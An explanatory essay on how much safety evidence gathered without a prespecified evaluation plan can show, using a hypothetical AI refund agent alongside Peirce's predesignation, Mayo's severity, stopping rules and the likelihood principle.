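# Safety evidence gathered without a prespecified evaluation plan

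## What is a prespecified evaluation plan, and what is missing without one?

A prespecified evaluation plan records, before anyone sees the results, what a test should show and how the testers will run, score, end and report it. Medical researchers have worked this way for years. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of trials, opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries. Psychologists and economists adopted the practice later, after large projects failed to replicate many published findings. They call it preregistration, which *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) defines as a public commitment to one's hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting any data.

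Much of what people know about the safety of a working system comes from evidence gathered without a prespecified evaluation plan, which means nobody decided beforehand what would count as a case or as a failure. For example, a customer complains, an engineer reads a few logs, or somebody spends an afternoon trying to break the system and fails.

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent (a language model with access to tools, here the payment system) to handle refunds. It has no evaluation plan, but it has a file of evidence: 400 transcripts that engineers read when they had time, noting no serious failures; notes from one afternoon of improvised attacks that found nothing; and a customer's report of one serious failure. The company wants to claim that fewer than one task in 100 goes seriously wrong.

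*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a system that fails once in 100 tries has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 roughly independent tries without a failure. The company has more than that, with 400 transcripts, but the calculation assumes a defined set of cases, a way of drawing them and a definition of failure, and the company settled none of these.

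### What a plan fixes

Lists of what a plan should contain vary a lot in length. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) bases its list on a review of 52 papers on AI evaluation, and the detailed version is pages long. Vaccaro's template includes details as small as the retry limit and the date of access to the model. Most of what these lists contain fits under eight headings, and if a heading is left blank, something specific about the refund agent remains unknown.

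- The claim. If the company chose "one in 100" after looking at what the file would bear, nobody can tell whether the file tested the claim or suggested it.
- The population of cases, meaning the tasks that the claim covers. Without it, a reader does not know whether the rate describes all refunds, or only refunds in English, or only those since the last model update.
- The sampling, meaning the rule that picks cases out of the population. Without it, nobody knows how far the 400 transcripts resemble the ones that stayed unread.
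- The scoring rule. "No serious failure noted" may mean that none occurred, or that a reader saw a double payment and thought it minor.
- The stopping point. Perhaps the engineers ran out of time, and perhaps they stopped because the record looked good; without a rule the two look alike.
- The analysis, which turns scores into a number. Without it, nobody knows how many other ways of counting somebody tried first.
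- The pass mark. Without one, it is unclear whether any result would have made the company drop the claim.
- The reporting. If nobody promised to report everything, there may have been other afternoons of attacks that went differently.

These gaps also appear in formal work. Kaur gives an example from the model card (the document a developer publishes about a model) for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic ran 328 held-out prompts and reported four on which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But it sampled five responses per prompt, so it scored 1,640 responses, while the count of four refers to prompts. The card omits the number of harmful responses, so outside readers can't work out how often a single response, which is what a user receives, was harmful.

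A plan can specify different steps for different results. Vaccaro's template allows this if researchers write the steps down before they see the pilot results. For instance, they can plan to lengthen the context if pilot accuracy falls below 20% and to switch to harder items if it exceeds 90%. Reuel and colleagues distinguish plans made before building the evaluation from plans made after building it but before running it, and they ask evaluators to record each later departure from the plan, with the time and reason.

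### Incidents, spot checks and ad hoc tests

The customer's report concerns an incident, a harmful or unauthorised event that someone noticed in use or during other work. Nobody sampled this case from a larger set. The company probably knows how many tasks it ran, but not how many failures customers missed or didn't report. Somebody judged the failure to be serious after it happened, and whether it was reported depended on one customer's willingness to fill in a complaints form.

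The 400 transcripts are spot checks, inspections of a few cases that someone picked by convenience or suspicion. The cases come from real use and the denominator is known, but there is no record of a selection rule, a scoring rule or a stopping point. Convenience and suspicion also bias the selection in opposite directions. An engineer with ten minutes to spare opens a short transcript, while one who suspects a problem opens one that looks bad, and the file doesn't record who chose for which reason.

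The afternoon of attacks was an ad hoc test, where the tester makes up the cases along the way. It has a purpose, which the other two may lack, but it has no population for the cases to represent and no obvious unit to count. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the one before, has run one trial. A second trial would mean starting over with another operator or another random seed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the outcomes of red-teaming, in which a group of evaluators searches for vulnerabilities, also vary with who does the attacking, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. If the refund company's notes leave those things out, readers can conclude very little from "found nothing".

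### Existence claims and rate claims

How much the lack of a plan matters depends on what the company wants to claim. An existence claim says that a system can fail in a given way, for example that the agent can pay the same refund twice. One case from any source establishes it, without a sampling rule, as long as someone checks that the failure really happened. A rate claim, that failures occur less often than a stated rate under stated conditions, depends on nearly everything in the list above.

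*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a study of when the success rates of attacks on AI systems can be compared, similarly distinguishes red-teaming that produces examples of undesirable behaviour from red-teaming that quantifies it. The study's measurement theory suits the second kind much better than the first.

The company's one incident therefore can't be weighed directly against its 400 transcripts. The incident disproves the claim that the agent never fails seriously, but it is compatible with a serious failure rate below one in 100. The transcripts are at most evidence about that rate, and no number of them would change what the incident disproves.

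### Four terms for weighing evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. The philosopher Deborah Mayo works through a small example in *Tour II Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019), using hypotheses from the statistician Richard Royall. A new treatment succeeds either 80% of the time or 20% of the time. Four patients take it, and the results are success, success, failure, success. If the success rate is 80%, the probability of that sequence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1024. If the rate is 20%, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0064. The likelihood ratio is 16 in favour of the 80% hypothesis.

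A ratio near 1 means that the evidence hardly distinguishes the two hypotheses. In Kaur's example, a model produces no harmful output in 520 prompts, and the question is whether it causes harm once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. The clean run is 0.77 times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it only slightly favours the lower rate. The calculation is different for an existence claim, such as "this system can do it". If a procedure for confirming failures raises a false alarm one time in 20, a confirmed failure favours that claim by a ratio of about 20. Kaur warns against comparing this figure with the 0.77, because one concerns whether the system can fail in this way and the other concerns how often it does.

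A p-value is the probability, on a stated statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), published on behalf of the American Statistical Association, gives roughly this informal definition. In a larger version of Royall's example, nine of 17 patients improve. If the treatment's true success rate is only 20%, the chance of nine or more successes is about 0.003. People often misread this as the probability that the treatment is no better than the old one. The same result gives a likelihood ratio of only 4 for an 80% success rate over a 20% one, because a true rate of 80% would typically produce more than nine successes. The same data can therefore give a tiny p-value and a modest likelihood ratio.

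An error probability is how often a procedure would lead to a wrong conclusion if someone repeated it. Suppose a company certifies any model that completes 520 prompts without causing harm. By Kaur's figures, a model that causes harm once in 1,000 prompts would pass about 59% of the time.

A large likelihood ratio can come from a procedure with a high probability of error, as Royall shows with a card example. Suppose someone shuffles a deck, turns over the top card, and finds the ace of diamonds. This result was certain if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds and had a one in 52 chance if the deck is ordinary, so the likelihood ratio is 52 in favour of the trick deck. But a person who sees the card before naming the trick deck will get a ratio of 52 every time, so when the deck is ordinary, the procedure misleads with probability 1. Mayo considers this a serious objection to treating the likelihood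 ratio as a full account of evidence. Royall accepts the calculation but sees no defect. He holds that the card does favour the trick deck, and that anyone who remains unconvinced had good reason to think trick decks rare.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when what people examine or report depends on what they found or were likely to find. Suppose an analyst runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, and a reader who sees only that result will mistake it for a discovery. Wasserstein and Lazar say that nobody can draw valid conclusions from p-values without at least knowing how many analyses the researchers ran, which ones, and how they chose what to report.

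Suppose the refund agent has handled 1,000 tasks. 950 were routine and went fine. The other 50 were disputes, and 20 of those went seriously wrong. The true rate of serious failure is therefore two in 100, twice what the company wants to claim. Disputes produce long transcripts, so engineers who skip the long ones can read 400 transcripts and truthfully report no serious failures.

### A plan, a good plan and a public record

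People who ask whether an evaluation "was preregistered" tend to conflate whether a plan existed, whether it was any good, and whether it was followed. The refund company could have written down in January that it would read the 400 shortest transcripts and let the sales director decide what counted as serious. That would be a prespecified plan, but following it exactly would produce little useful evidence.

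Plans made in good faith also start out with faults. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how the terms of an evaluation alter the ranking of prediction models, had a registered protocol. Its log lists 147 amendments, and the researchers halted four defective launches and reworked them. They deserve credit for keeping a log that lets readers see what changed, but the log also suggests how flawed a first plan can be.

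Other people also need a way to check that the plan came first. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model has dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. They ask developers to state what results would have falsified their conclusions, and whether they preregistered those conditions. They say the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. If publishing some details would be hazardous, they want the developer to give those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it.

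A publicly registered plan can also be dishonest. Vaccaro concedes that researchers could explore widely, find the set-up that works, and then register only that. Her template asks them to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, but they could lie, though at some risk. Registering a plan before the tested model is released gives firmer protection, because it is hard to tune a plan to results that don't exist yet. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the researchers first ran their tests on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered the full protocol and a rule for which future models would be eligible. They then tested six models released after that date, treating only the first as the confirmatory test.

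The opposite case matters more for the refund company. Suppose one of its engineers habitually opened every fiftieth transcript and applied the same standard for a serious failure each time, and never told anyone. Her procedure would be reasonable, but an outsider looking at the file could not distinguish her readings from those of a colleague who opened whichever transcripts looked quick to read. Does the lack of a plan weaken the evidence itself, or only people's ability to judge how strong it is? Can either loss be reversed?

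## Why would stating a test in advance change what its result shows?

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that choosing what to look for after seeing a sample weakens the evidence itself, not just other people's ability to judge it. His remedy, which he called predesignation, was to choose the property of interest before drawing the sample. His illustration comes from "The Order of Nature", an 1878 essay collected in *Chance, Love, and Logic* (Peirce, 1923).

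### The five poets

Peirce took the ages at death of the first five poets in a biographical dictionary: Aagard 48, Abeille 70, Abulola 84, Abunowas 48 and Accords 45. He then found three properties shared by all five ages.

- The difference between the two digits, divided by three, leaves a remainder of one.
- The first digit raised to the power of the second, divided by three, leaves a remainder of one.
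- The prime factors, with one included, add up to a multiple of three.

The first property holds because the digits differ by 4 in 84 and both 48s, by 7 in 70, and by 1 in 45, and each of these differences leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by three. The other two properties also hold. For example, 70 has the prime factors 2, 5 and 7, which add up to 15 when 1 is included.

Nobody would bet that the sixth poet's age will fit the pattern, even though the pattern is rarer than it looks. Only 19 of the 50 ages from 40 to 89 have the first property, so if all those ages were equally likely, five poets in a row would have it less than 1% of the time. This would be puzzling if Peirce had named the property before opening the dictionary, but he looked at the ages first and then tried different calculations until one fitted, and there is no limit to the calculations he could have tried.

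He also proves that a search of this kind can't fail. Any two things, A and B, share the property of being either A or B, and nothing else has it. The same construction works for any number of things. The property is trivial, but it shows that every sample has some peculiarity, so merely finding one is no evidence about cases outside the sample.

Peirce concludes that a property noticed in a sample can only suggest that it may be common in the whole class. Finding out whether it is requires a second sample. Now that the first property of the poets is on record, drawing five more poets at random would test it. The search for a property is over, so the figure of less than 1% applies to the one that remains.

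Peirce then softens the rule. People care about only a limited number of properties in any class of things, and they would check any sample for those whether or not they had announced it. He calls such properties "predetermined" and accepts the inference, though as a less secure one. Some unplanned evidence can therefore still count. Everyone at the refund company already knew that paying a customer twice is bad, so an engineer who spots a double payment in a transcript hasn't searched for whatever pattern might turn up, as Peirce did with the digits. Finding that the agent's mistakes all fall on dates divisible by seven would be the result of that kind of search.

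### The fuller rule

Five years later, in "A Theory of Probable Inference" (1883, in *Studies in Logic*), Peirce explained more carefully why the order matters. He takes the probability of an inference to be the proportion of true conclusions among all those that the same rule of inference would yield. Someone who decides in advance which property to look for and how many cases to draw, and resolves to infer that the whole class has about the same proportion as the sample, has already made the inference except for the number. This rule will usually give a proportion close to the true one. Someone who draws the sample first and then hunts for a property is following a different rule, which produces a confident conclusion whether or not there is anything to find.

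The poets reappear in this paper, with Abeille's age at death now 76 instead of 70. All three properties hold for 76 too.

A more serious example comes from the chemist Lyon Playfair, whom Peirce considered an accomplished reasoner. Playfair found that the specific gravity (density relative to water) of carbon was 3.48 as diamond, 2.29 as graphite and 1.88 as charcoal. Carbon has an atomic weight of 12, and the square root, cube root and fourth root of 12 are strikingly close to those figures, at 3.46, 2.29 and 1.86. Playfair thought it probable that the specific gravities of other elements would also be roots of their atomic weights.

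Silicon came next, with an atomic weight of 28. The specific gravity of one form was close to the fourth root of 28, but that of the other matched no root until Playfair halved the atomic weight and took the cube root of 14. Boron needed another fraction. Peirce refuses to count these as successes because Playfair changed the formula to fit them. The formula was already set for the remaining eight specific gravities, from six other elements, and it held for four of them.

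To check whether four out of eight was a good result, Peirce listed the nine elements in order of atomic weight and paired the specific gravities from one end of the list with the atomic weights from the other. If Playfair had found a real law, these mismatched pairs should have fitted it much less often than the true ones. They fitted it often enough that Peirce attributed Playfair's successes to chance.

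Peirce mentions another objection to Playfair in a footnote. Specific gravity compares a substance with water, and if chemists had chosen another standard, all the roots would have come out differently. The law was therefore very improbable before anyone tested it. But Peirce says this shows only that Playfair probably committed some fallacy, not what the fallacy was. The distinction is useful because a proposal's plausibility doesn't tell us how well it has been tested.

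Peirce's other scientific example, Bode's law, works less well. The law is a simple formula for the distances of the planets from the sun, which astronomers built from the planets they knew. It fitted Uranus, discovered in 1781, and failed with Neptune in 1846, though Peirce says it failed with the first true planet discovered after its publication. Peirce holds that a second sample is necessary, but this case shows that one success with a second sample doesn't settle whether a formula holds.

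The 1883 paper also puts numbers on the earlier concession about properties that interest people. The "probable error" of an estimate is the margin that it has an even chance of staying within. If someone estimates 1,000 different proportions from the same sample, the margin only has to be about five times as wide to give an even chance that all 1,000 estimates stay within it. Since margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, 25 times as many cases bring the margin back to its original width. For ten billion properties, 100 times as many cases are enough.

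Peirce doubts that the universe has ten billion properties to consider, and thinks the striking ones in any class seldom number as many as 1,000. So he concludes that when the sample is very large and the common property very striking, failing to name the property in advance "is not an important fault". He is much stricter about small samples, where he thinks a suggestion from the data carries a little weight but people naturally give it too much. He recommends ignoring it until something else makes it more plausible.

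Having 400 transcripts isn't enough for the refund company to rely on this concession. Peirce also requires that the cases be drawn from the class at random, and deciding beforehand what to look for doesn't make the sample random. An engineer can know exactly what a serious failure is and still read only the short transcripts.

### Mayo's account of severity

Deborah Mayo builds on Peirce's idea that the way people arrive at a claim affects how well the data support it. Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, holds that evidence warrants a claim to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test. A test is severe if it would very probably have revealed a specific flaw in the claim, had the flaw been there, and it revealed none. (Karl Popper had earlier used the word for a related idea.)

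Mayo gives the example of someone who uses ten stable, well-calibrated methods to check for weight gain over some period and finds almost no change. The claim that this person hasn't gained weight passes a severe test, at least for gains large enough for the scales to detect, because ten good methods are very unlikely to all miss such a gain. Anyone who doubts the scales can test them on objects of known weight. This reasoning doesn't depend on what anyone wrote down beforehand. On Mayo's account, a plan matters only when its absence makes it easier for a false claim to pass.

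The same paper by Mayo gives a medical example of this. Researchers want to demonstrate the benefits of hormone replacement therapy. They compare treated and untreated women on 20 outcomes, and one difference, say in memory, looks large enough to test. They find that it is significant at the 0.05 level and report that the therapy improves memory.

If the therapy does nothing and the 20 comparisons are independent, the chance that none of them gives a false positive is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The researchers would therefore have about a 64% chance of reporting some benefit from a useless treatment, and Mayo puts the severity with which the memory claim passed at about 0.36. The claim could still be true, but the researchers would probably have had something similar to report even if the therapy did nothing.

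Mayo argues that the other 19 outcomes matter because searching through them changed what could have happened, even though the measurements of memory are the same as they would have been in a study of memory alone. In that study, a useless treatment could produce a false alarm only through memory, whereas in the search it could do so through memory, sleep, mood or any of the others, and the researchers would have reported whichever one came up. The figure of 5% therefore applies to a study of memory alone, not to the search they carried out.

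The 64% depends heavily on assuming that the outcomes are independent, which they almost certainly aren't. All 20 come from the same women, and a woman who sleeps badly will probably also score worse on mood and memory. If the outcomes moved together perfectly, they would amount to one outcome, and the chance of a false alarm would be 5% again. A different kind of dependence could in principle push the chance above 64%. The calculation goes back to the social scientist Hanan Selvin, who assumed independence for simplicity and warned that the true level would be extremely difficult to compute with real data. So a reader who learns that the researchers searched 20 outcomes knows that 5% is probably too low, but not what the right figure is.

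*Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (Mayo, 1996) describes a study from the late 1940s in which researchers looked for links between how parents had weaned and toilet-trained their infants and the children's later personalities. They ran 460 significance tests. Eighteen results were significant at the 0.05 level, and 11 of these went in the direction that psychoanalytic writers expected. A reader who saw only those 11 might have thought they supported psychoanalysis fairly well. But chance alone would be expected to produce about 23 significant results in 460 tests at that level, which is more than the study found.

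Mayo objects to people reporting what they found as though they had looked for nothing else, not to the searching itself. Someone who takes the search into account, whom she calls an "honest hunter", can sometimes still reach a positive conclusion. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of two or more significant results is about 26%, of three or more about 8%, and of four or more under 2%. Four significant results out of 20 would therefore be good evidence that at least one effect is real, though they wouldn't show which. This reasoning requires knowing that there were 20 comparisons, and people who work without a plan tend to forget to record that number.

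Clark Glymour and three colleagues developed a computer program that searches data for causal models. In 1987 they objected that this standard means judging a search by its worst case, in which none of the variables has any connection with the others, even though researchers usually have good reason to expect some real connections. Mayo replies that people use a significance test to rule out chance, and those who already have solid grounds for ruling it out don't need the test. If they do rely on it, they have to get its error probability right.

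That reply seems correct about the 0.05, since the number is wrong after a search, but it may not answer the whole complaint. A doctor with strong independent grounds for expecting memory to improve might reasonably take the memory result more seriously than the severity of 0.36 suggests, and Mayo's calculation doesn't use those grounds.

### When the same data can both suggest a claim and support it

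Some philosophers have argued that data which suggested a hypothesis can never support it. A hypothesis built to fit the data was bound to fit, they say, so the fit can't count as a test.

Mayo thinks this confuses two probabilities. One is the chance that the procedure ends by passing some hypothesis, which is indeed 100% for a hypothesis built to fit the data. The other is the chance that it passes a false hypothesis, which can be tiny or even zero. In her example, she averages the admission-test scores of the students in her logic class and arrives at the hypothesis that their average is 1121. The data were certain to fit whatever average she calculated, but that average can't be wrong unless she made an arithmetic mistake, so it would be silly to demand a second class to test it on.

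Opinion polls work in nearly the same way. A pollster finds that 45% of a random sample approve of the president, and estimates that between 42% and 48% of the population do. The pollster built that range around the result, so only the method for building it was set in advance. With the usual margin of error, about 95% of ranges built this way contain the true figure.

Tracing the cause of something that has already happened can be just as reliable. After someone dented Mayo's 1976 Camaro, she looked for a type of car whose tail fin matched the dent perfectly and concluded that a car of that type had done it. She based this hypothesis entirely on the dent, but it was practically impossible for anything else to have left that shape.

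The World Trade Center bombing of February 1993 led to both good and bad uses of known facts. Within 24 hours, 19 callers had claimed responsibility. Meanwhile, investigators recovered a piece of a truck chassis with an identification number under the soot, and the number led them to the man who had rented the van. Mayo points out that both the callers and the investigators were fitting a name to an explosion that had already happened. The calls were weak evidence because anyone who had heard the news could make one, guilty or not, whereas a number on the wreckage was very unlikely to lead to an unrelated van.

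A search through a DNA database looks more like the hormone study, because the police may compare one crime-scene profile with a million people and report the single match. How much the search weakens the evidence depends on how rare the profile is. Suppose that one unrelated person in a billion would share it by coincidence. In a database of a million, the chance of even one coincidental match is then about one in 1,000, so a match is still strong evidence (leaving aside relatives and laboratory mistakes). Now suppose that the police search the same database, again without naming a suspect in advance, but the sample has decayed and only a partial profile remains, which one person in a million would share. The chance of at least one coincidental match rises to about 63%, almost the same as in the hormone study, so the police should not treat the match as if they had tested a single suspect.

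Fresh data would be worse for checking the assumptions behind a statistical test, such as the assumption that the trials were independent of each other. Statisticians routinely check these assumptions on the same data they are about to analyse. The philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz thought this was embarrassing for a school that condemns others for testing hypotheses on the data that suggested them. Mayo sees no inconsistency, because the question is whether these particular trials were independent, and examining them is likely to answer it better than examining trials from a new experiment.

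Mayo's rule is looser than Peirce's, though closer to his practice than it may seem. In *Studies in Logic*, he recognises a manuscript as his own from two or three words, and describes a chemist who is satisfied that a solution contains gold once it gives a certain purple precipitate. He doesn't demand a second sample in either case. Mayo adds a reason that covers these cases as well as the poets, which is that whether a search did any damage depends on how much it raised the chance of ending up with a false claim.

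This question can be hard to answer for unplanned evidence. If the refund company's engineers trace a double payment through the logs to a request that the agent sent twice, it hardly matters that they hadn't thought of that explanation beforehand. It matters a great deal if they sort the same logs by customer age, hour of the day and message length until one group looks worse than the rest, and they would then need to remember how many ways of sorting they tried.

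### Planned tests that show little

Stating a test in advance guards against one way of being wrong, but a test can be wrong in many others. Mayo imagines a pollster who will report that at least half the population approve of the president, whatever the sample shows. Even if the pollster published this procedure a year ahead and followed it exactly, it would have no chance of detecting that the president was unpopular.

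Few real tests are as bad as that, but a milder version is common. The psychologist Paul Meehl warned that in social science nearly everything correlates with everything else to some extent. A researcher can therefore name a single correlation in advance, find it, properly rule out chance, and still have poor evidence for the theory that predicted it, because the correlation would probably exist even if the theory were false. A hormone study that looked only at memory could have a similar problem. If the women chose whether to take the hormones, and the ones who did were better educated, they might do better on memory tests because of their education alone.

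A test can also be too small. Suppose the refund company now defines a serious failure and publicly commits to drawing 20 tasks at random. If none of them ends in a serious failure, it will claim that fewer than one task in 100 does. Suppose also that the true rate is two in 100. Each task then has a 98% chance of avoiding a serious failure, so the agent would pass the test about two times in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). Against that failure rate, the test's severity is about 0.33, slightly worse than Mayo's figure for the memory claim that researchers had picked out of 20. The company could have calculated this before running any tasks, and would have found that it needed 149 of them to bring the agent's chance of passing below 5%.

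## If the data are the same, why should the investigator's plan matter?

Calculations of severity depend on results that didn't happen. If the refund company draws 20 tasks and sees no serious failures, the 67% chance that a bad agent would have done as well comes from imagining the same test repeated many times under the same plan. A different plan could give a different figure, even with the same 20 clean tasks. Many statisticians and philosophers find this absurd because they think that, once the data are in, the investigator's intentions shouldn't change the strength of the evidence.

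Most of these critics are likelihoodists or Bayesians. In both approaches the data matter only through the likelihood, which is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the observed data. Likelihoodists measure evidence only by the likelihood ratio, which compares the likelihoods of two hypotheses. Their basic rule, which Mayo takes from the philosopher Ian Hacking in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, is that data favour whichever hypothesis made them more probable. Bayesians also give each hypothesis a prior probability before seeing the data, then multiply the prior odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds.

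### Nine heads and three tails

*Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (Lindley and Phillips, 1976) gives the standard example. Someone tosses a coin 12 times, gets nine heads and three tails, and wants to know whether the coin favours heads.

Suppose she had planned to toss the coin 12 times. The results at least as extreme as hers are 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads. A fair coin produces one of these in 299 of the 4,096 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.073.

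Now suppose she had planned to keep tossing until the third tail. A result at least as extreme would be nine or more heads before the third tail, which happens whenever the first 11 tosses include no more than two tails. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of 11 tosses, 67 meet that condition, so the p-value is 0.033. At the usual threshold of 0.05, her evidence of bias is significant under this plan but not under the other, even though the tosses are the same.

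Likelihood ratios, by contrast, are the same under both plans. If θ is the coin's probability of heads, the probability of nine heads and three tails under the plan for 12 tosses is 220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³, because the three tails can fall in 220 different sets of places. Under the plan to stop at the third tail, the last toss has to be a tail, which leaves 55 ways to place the other two, so the probability is 55 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³. The two expressions differ only by a constant factor of four, which cancels out of any likelihood ratio. Under both plans, the result is about 4.8 times as probable with a coin that lands heads 75% of the time as with a fair coin.

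Under the likelihood principle, which generalises this, if two experiments concern the same unknown quantity and their results have proportional likelihoods, the results have the same evidential import for that quantity (*ReBlogging the Likelihood Principle #2*, 2011). It follows that the stopping rule, which determines when an experiment ends, usually makes no difference to the evidence. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage concluded in 1963 that investigators need no plan for stopping, and may stop "when tired, when interrupted by your telephone, when you run out of money" (quoted in Fletcher, *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, 2023).

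On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody wrote down why the refund company's engineers stopped reading after 400 transcripts.

### Are stopping rules only private intentions?

Savage had learned the principle in 1952 from another statistician, George Barnard. Barnard argued then that the design of an experiment with no fixed length is only what the experimenter intended, and nobody else can observe those intentions. Savage told this story at a 1959 meeting, recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage and others, 1962). He added that he had never been comfortable with the argument, though he was sure of its conclusion.

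The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach later sharpened the argument with an example. Two scientists run a trial together, each privately intending to stop by a different rule, and the result happens to satisfy both. It seems odd that the strength of the evidence should depend on whose rule we consider.

Mayo replies that every part of an experiment's design reflects somebody's intentions, including the sample size and the choice of hypothesis, and nobody thinks this makes the design irrelevant. She cares about the stopping rule because it changes how often the procedure leads to a wrong conclusion. In an earlier paper, *Stopping rules as experimental design* (2019), Fletcher adds that intentions are not very hidden anyway, since criminal courts routinely establish them and experimenters usually report their stopping rules. An error statistician (someone who, like Mayo, judges evidence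 by the error probabilities of the procedure that produced it) could answer that the real stopping rule depends on what the two scientists would have done if they had disagreed.

These replies work better for formal experiments than for the refund company's file. Engineers who read transcripts when they had time may never have had a stopping rule, even privately, and there may be no fact about what they would have done if the tenth transcript had been alarming. In that case, an error statistician can calculate error probabilities only for a procedure she invents.

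### Repeated looks at accumulating data

Suppose a doctor compares two painkillers, tests for a significant difference after every new patient, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. If the drugs are equally good, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm across many tests is much higher.

Statisticians had known for decades that a doctor who kept testing as data accumulated would be certain to find a significant difference eventually, even if none existed, but they didn't know how quickly the risk grew. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this for several kinds of data, including the chance of a significant result within the first 50 tests. Mayo reproduces figures from a later book by Armitage in which the chance of a false alarm is about 0.3 by the 30th patient and 0.39 by the 100th.

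Even a few looks at the data can raise the false-alarm rate substantially. In one case that Klim McPherson worked out in 1974, ten looks raised it from 5% to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*. McPherson also calculated that requiring a p-value below 0.0107 at each of the ten looks brings the overall rate back to 5%. Error statisticians therefore have no objection to looking early, as long as the investigators decide beforehand how often they will look and set a stricter threshold for each look.

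At the 1959 meeting, Armitage accepted that likelihood ratios do not depend on the stopping rule, but he thought this was a weakness. He said that if an investigator deliberately stops when the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that."

### The 1/k bound

Armitage also asked Savage whether Bayesians didn't have the same problem. Couldn't a sufficiently stubborn experimenter get any conclusion out of them too?

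Savage answered with the example of an urn that holds either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. An experimenter wants to persuade people that the urn is mostly red. He draws a ball, puts it back, and repeats this until the likelihood ratio in favour of "mostly red" exceeds 10. Each red ball multiplies the ratio by three and each black ball divides it by three, so he must draw three more reds than blacks, which brings the ratio to 27. If the urn is mostly black, his chance of ever reaching that ratio is one in 27, even if he draws forever.

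The general result is that, for two hypotheses fixed in advance, a likelihood ratio of k or more against the true one arises with probability at most 1/k, whatever the stopping rule. The proof is short. List every sequence of results on which the experimenter would stop with a ratio of at least k in favour of the false hypothesis. Each sequence on the list is at least k times as probable under the false hypothesis as under the true one. Added together, the sequences can't have a probability above 1 under the false hypothesis, so they can't have a probability above 1/k under the true one. A different stopping rule would put different sequences on the list, but the argument works for any list. (E-values, a more recent way of measuring evidence, rely on the same argument.)

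So an investigator who keeps collecting data is certain to get a false alarm eventually with a significance test, but will usually fail to get one when comparing two fixed hypotheses and requiring a high likelihood ratio. This answers Armitage's question about extreme cases, but comparing fixed hypotheses gives much less protection against weak misleading evidence. Fletcher imagines a biologist who catches fruit flies to find out whether 50% or 60% of them have white eyes. She stops as soon as the evidence favours 60% at all, or after seven flies. If the truth is 50%, she has about a 73% chance of stopping with evidence for 60%. If she had planned to catch only one fly, the chance would have been 50%. If the first fly has white eyes, she stops after one fly under either plan, and under the stopping rule principle the two experiments provide equally good evidence for 60%.

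Fletcher thinks that such a difference in reliability should matter. A likelihoodist can answer that the ratio in this example never exceeds 1.2, so the biologist has hardly any evidence and shouldn't claim much. That reply seems fair when someone reports the ratio, but it doesn't help when they report only that the data "favoured" 60%.

The bound also becomes weaker when a hypothesis covers a range of values. Savage considered a Bayesian who wants to know whether some quantity is above or below zero. If it is below, an experimenter determined to raise her odds on "above" tenfold has, on average, at most a one in ten chance of succeeding, with the values below zero weighted by her prior. Savage admitted that if the quantity is only very slightly below zero, the experimenter is almost sure to succeed. He didn't think this mattered, because she had started out confident that the quantity wasn't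 so close to zero, but it matters a lot to somebody who doesn't share her prior.

### When the data choose the hypothesis

The proof requires a false hypothesis named beforehand. It relies on the fact that the listed sequences can't have a total probability above 1 under that one hypothesis. If the investigator may pick a new hypothesis for each sequence, the total can exceed 1.

That is why someone who names Royall's trick deck only after seeing the card can get a ratio of 52 every time. Choosing from a short list also weakens the bound. If an investigator lists 20 rival hypotheses beforehand and afterwards reports the one that fits best, the chance of a misleading ratio of k or more can be as high as 20/k. For a ratio of 20, that limit is 100%, so the bound offers no protection.

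A less obvious version occurs in ordinary statistics. Suppose someone measures a quantity whose true value is zero and keeps collecting data until the average is two standard errors away from zero (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average). The best-fitting value is then the average itself, and its likelihood ratio against zero is about 7.4. This is certain to happen if the investigator continues for long enough, whereas the 1/k bound, if it applied, would limit the chance to 14%. In *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), Mayo describes searching for the best-fitting alternative as the same sort of problem as stopping when one likes.

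A Bayesian avoids this by spreading a prior over the possible values before seeing any data, instead of picking the best one afterwards. Suppose that single measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and that the prior for the true value, if it isn't zero, is a bell curve centred on zero with the same standard deviation. After ten measurements, an average two standard errors from zero favours a real effect by a ratio of about 1.9. After 10,000 measurements, an average two standard errors from zero favours zero by a ratio of about 13.5, because it is so close to zero that most of the values in the prior would have produced averages much further away. An experimenter who keeps measuring until the average is two standard errors from zero will get there, but the longer it takes, the weaker the evidence for an effect.

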